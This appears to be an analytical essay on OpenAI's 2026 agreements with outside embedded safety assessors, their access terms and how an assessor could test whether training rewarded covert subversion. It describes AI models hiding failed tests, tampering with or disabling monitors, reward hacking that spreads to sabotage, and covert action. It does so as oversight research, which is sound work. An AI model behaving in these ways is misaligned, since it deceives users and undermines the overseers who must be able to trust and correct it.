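OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of their wording. Apollo will study subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions, and will assess four claims:

- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
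- The models have not attempted it in use inside OpenAI.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These may well be Apollo's own claims. The page for Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists a blog post from 1 October about four claims that every safety case (a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough) must make. If they are the same four, Apollo chose what to test, which makes its work more independent than a review of OpenAI's own questions would be.

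METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints, trajectories from training and testing, and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities and designs the experiments within the agreed limits. OpenAI says in a footnote that METR had proposed something larger, a broad survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

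Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are and what they leave out. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations), will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that it values its independence. Even so, Goodfire's work helping OpenAI debug its models is different from a public assessment of their safety.

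Apollo and Transluce have disclosed the most about their terms.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Material from training | Selected checkpoints, training data, trajectories with rewards, and records of interventions in training | Many transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers who can provide context |
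| What OpenAI may have removed | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Main limit on what the assessor may publish | Nothing from conversations with staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

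Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks. METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments either, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Some of these terms are better than those METR had in June, when OpenAI could veto METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers whether redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish what further access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes to that committee.

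Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI discarded an earlier training run that had rewarded tampering with a monitor. Under the rule about staff conversations, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the records showed it. Otherwise Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule keeps mistaken gossip out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI influence over the evidence that would be most useful when the records are incomplete.

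Transluce's restriction on internal-only models seems harder to defend, because outsiders cannot test those models for themselves. OpenAI's board committee will receive the results for those models, but the public will not.

### Testing whether training rewarded subversion

Of Apollo's four claims, the one about incentives is the most unusual for an outsider to examine. UA.News reports that Apollo will see the results of reinforcement learning runs with their rewards and whatever reasoning is available. An assessor with such records could calculate, among attempts at the same task,

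*I* = average reward of covert attempts − average reward of honest attempts

If *I* is positive, training pushes the model towards covert conduct on that task. The calculation has to compare attempts at the same or similar tasks, as an invented example shows. In this example, an attempt is covert if the agent hides a failed test from the user.

| Tasks | Covert attempts | Their average reward | Honest attempts | Their average reward |
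|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 0.40 | 60 | 0.10 |
| Easy | 5 | 1.00 | 95 | 0.90 |
| All | 45 | 0.47 | 155 | 0.59 |

Hiding the failure scores higher on both hard and easy tasks, so training encourages it. In the bottom row, however, hiding the failure appears to score lower, because most of the covert attempts were on hard tasks, where all scores are low. An assessor who saw only the company's overall averages would report that training favoured honesty. Access to individual trajectories is therefore much more useful than access to summaries.

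Someone also has to find the covert attempts. If an assessor examines 3,000 random trajectories from a run of 10 million and finds none where subversion earned a reward, the true share could still be 0.1 per cent, or 10,000 trajectories, by the same rule that applied to AISI's clean runs. If the assessor overlooks half of all subversion, the number could be 20,000. Searching for suspicious words instead of sampling at random would probably uncover more cases, but the assessor could then say less about what remained.

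Assessors can't easily tell from records alone whether 10,000 such trajectories would teach a model anything. A model might also learn subversion without being directly rewarded for it. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, training rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and the model went on to sabotage other work. So even if Apollo is right that training did not reward subversion, the training could still have caused it.

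### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to that.

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

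1. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and control their own reports.
2. A company should host several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree openly.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods and terms, and have direct contact with the company's board.
4. They should have protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if the company dislikes what they find.
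5. Their access should match that of highly privileged employees, except for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

OpenAI's agreements meet several of these conditions at least partly. The company has brought in four organisations with different specialities, and Transluce takes no payment, publishes its terms and can reach a board committee. It is less clear that the agreements meet the condition on redaction. The signatories would allow redaction only temporarily and to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, but OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove other non-public information, which could cover much of what an embedded assessor learns. The agreements clearly do not meet the fifth condition.

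*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. It also recommends that assessors cover how a company monitors its internal agents, which permissions it gives them, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's agreements are mostly about alignment and partly cover monitoring, but none of the four assessors focuses mainly on internal permissions. Apollo's and Transluce's assessments also have fixed terms, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.

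The letter and the GovAI paper are not independent judgements, since Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper are named on both. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, also signed the letter, in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted less access than he had called for, presumably because it thought limited access was better than none.

### Objections, and OpenAI's reasons

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Documents and approved researchers can answer the questions an assessor already has, but the assessor learns what else to ask by overhearing what staff worry about.

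The same article reports that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably make an employee with something awkward to report hesitate.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access while he still worked there, and wondered why they had to negotiate at all after Altman's public commitment.

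Both men know how OpenAI deals with outside assessors, but both may resent the company, so the facts they report deserve more weight than the motives they infer. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. He expects OpenAI's actions, justified or not, to make the remaining staff more cautious with assessors.

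Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and dictates different terms to each. (The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) thezvi is glad the assessments are happening, with partners he considers credible, but adds that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

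OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including checkpoints, source code and training data. A year earlier, outside evaluators could normally see far less.

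Some of the limits also have good reasons. CNA cites a Reuters report that AI companies fear assessors could pass secrets to rivals. OpenAI can reduce that risk by screening assessors, supplying the devices they use and restricting what leaves the building. It is less clear how a list of approved employees helps, because researchers on the list may know as many secrets as those left off it.

### Anthropic, Google and the law

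Anthropic has promised more access to an assessor with closer commercial ties. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on the same day as the open letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. It also says many details are still unsettled.

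Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies also have a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership. If that business is significant, Accenture fails the first of the Forum's conditions.

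An unpaid assessor would avoid this problem, and Anthropic is discussing such a role with METR. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubts METR's independence because it has links to people who work at or invest in Anthropic. METR says neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

The Forum's letter cites public support for embedded evaluators from executives including Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. Google does not appear to have named any such evaluators.

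All of these arrangements are voluntary rather than required by law. OpenAI presents its agreements as support for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it and other companies agreed in September to independent assessment. Tom's Guide notes, however, that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. A law requiring audits could set a minimum level of access and specify who chooses the auditor, so that assessors would not have to bargain for each document. The Forum's signatories want conditions like theirs to be standardised, codified and enforced.

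Courts and regulators may obtain records in the meantime. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The Federal Trade Commission has begun investigating several AI companies. California and the commission can both seek documents that OpenAI would rather not show an assessor. But they will be looking for breaches of the law and may have little interest in whether a particular safety reward worked.

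### What readers could learn from a favourable report

None of the four assessors had reported under these agreements when OpenAI announced them. Suppose Apollo concludes in 2027 that OpenAI's training gave its models no incentive to subvert, and OpenAI then removes the supporting trajectories as confidential.

If skilled assessors with a reputation to lose looked through specified records and did not find the problem, their report would be better evidence than the same statement from OpenAI. Large and obvious failures would then be unlikely, such as a scoring program that regularly rewarded agents for disabling a monitor. The report could also confirm plain facts about the training, such as that a safety reward existed and when OpenAI introduced it.

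Apollo could make the report more informative without publishing confidential evidence. It could say whether it drew its own random sample of trajectories or accepted one from OpenAI, and how many it examined. It could also plant known cases of subversion among the trajectories and report how many its readers or grading models caught, which would give an estimate of *d*, the detection probability.

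Readers still could not check Apollo's judgement. When Apollo and OpenAI published some of o3's transcripts, an outsider reread them and disputed what they showed. If all the transcripts are secret, no outsider can object that Apollo mistook a covert act for honest confusion. Another assessor could grade the same sample confidentially, and its agreement would be useful, but a gap in OpenAI's logs would mislead both. Agreement between METR and Apollo after examining the same run would have the same limitation.

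Apollo and OpenAI previously worked together to develop training against covert action and a way to measure reward-seeking. That work makes Apollo well qualified to look for these problems, but if OpenAI used a jointly developed method in the run under review, Apollo would partly be judging its own work.

Apollo would have the records of one training run and no comparison run, so even a thorough report would not be a replication. Apollo could not tell whether a second run would turn out the same. It can run new tests on the checkpoints, which would provide independent evidence of how they behave, but not of what made them behave that way.

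An assessor who could train models inside OpenAI would be in a much stronger position. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that outsiders who run their own experiments should ideally have much the same access to a company's code and computing systems, including the training code, as the company's own researchers. With that access, METR could train two small models that differed only in one safety reward and measure how often each misbehaved. OpenAI has promised Apollo computing power for independent testing, but that testing might not include training.

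Such an experiment would test a causal claim, and someone other than the developer would run it. It would still use OpenAI's code, environments and graders, so any flaw in them would affect both models. Readers who wanted to check the result without relying on OpenAI or the assessor would need enough detail about the method to try it on an open model.
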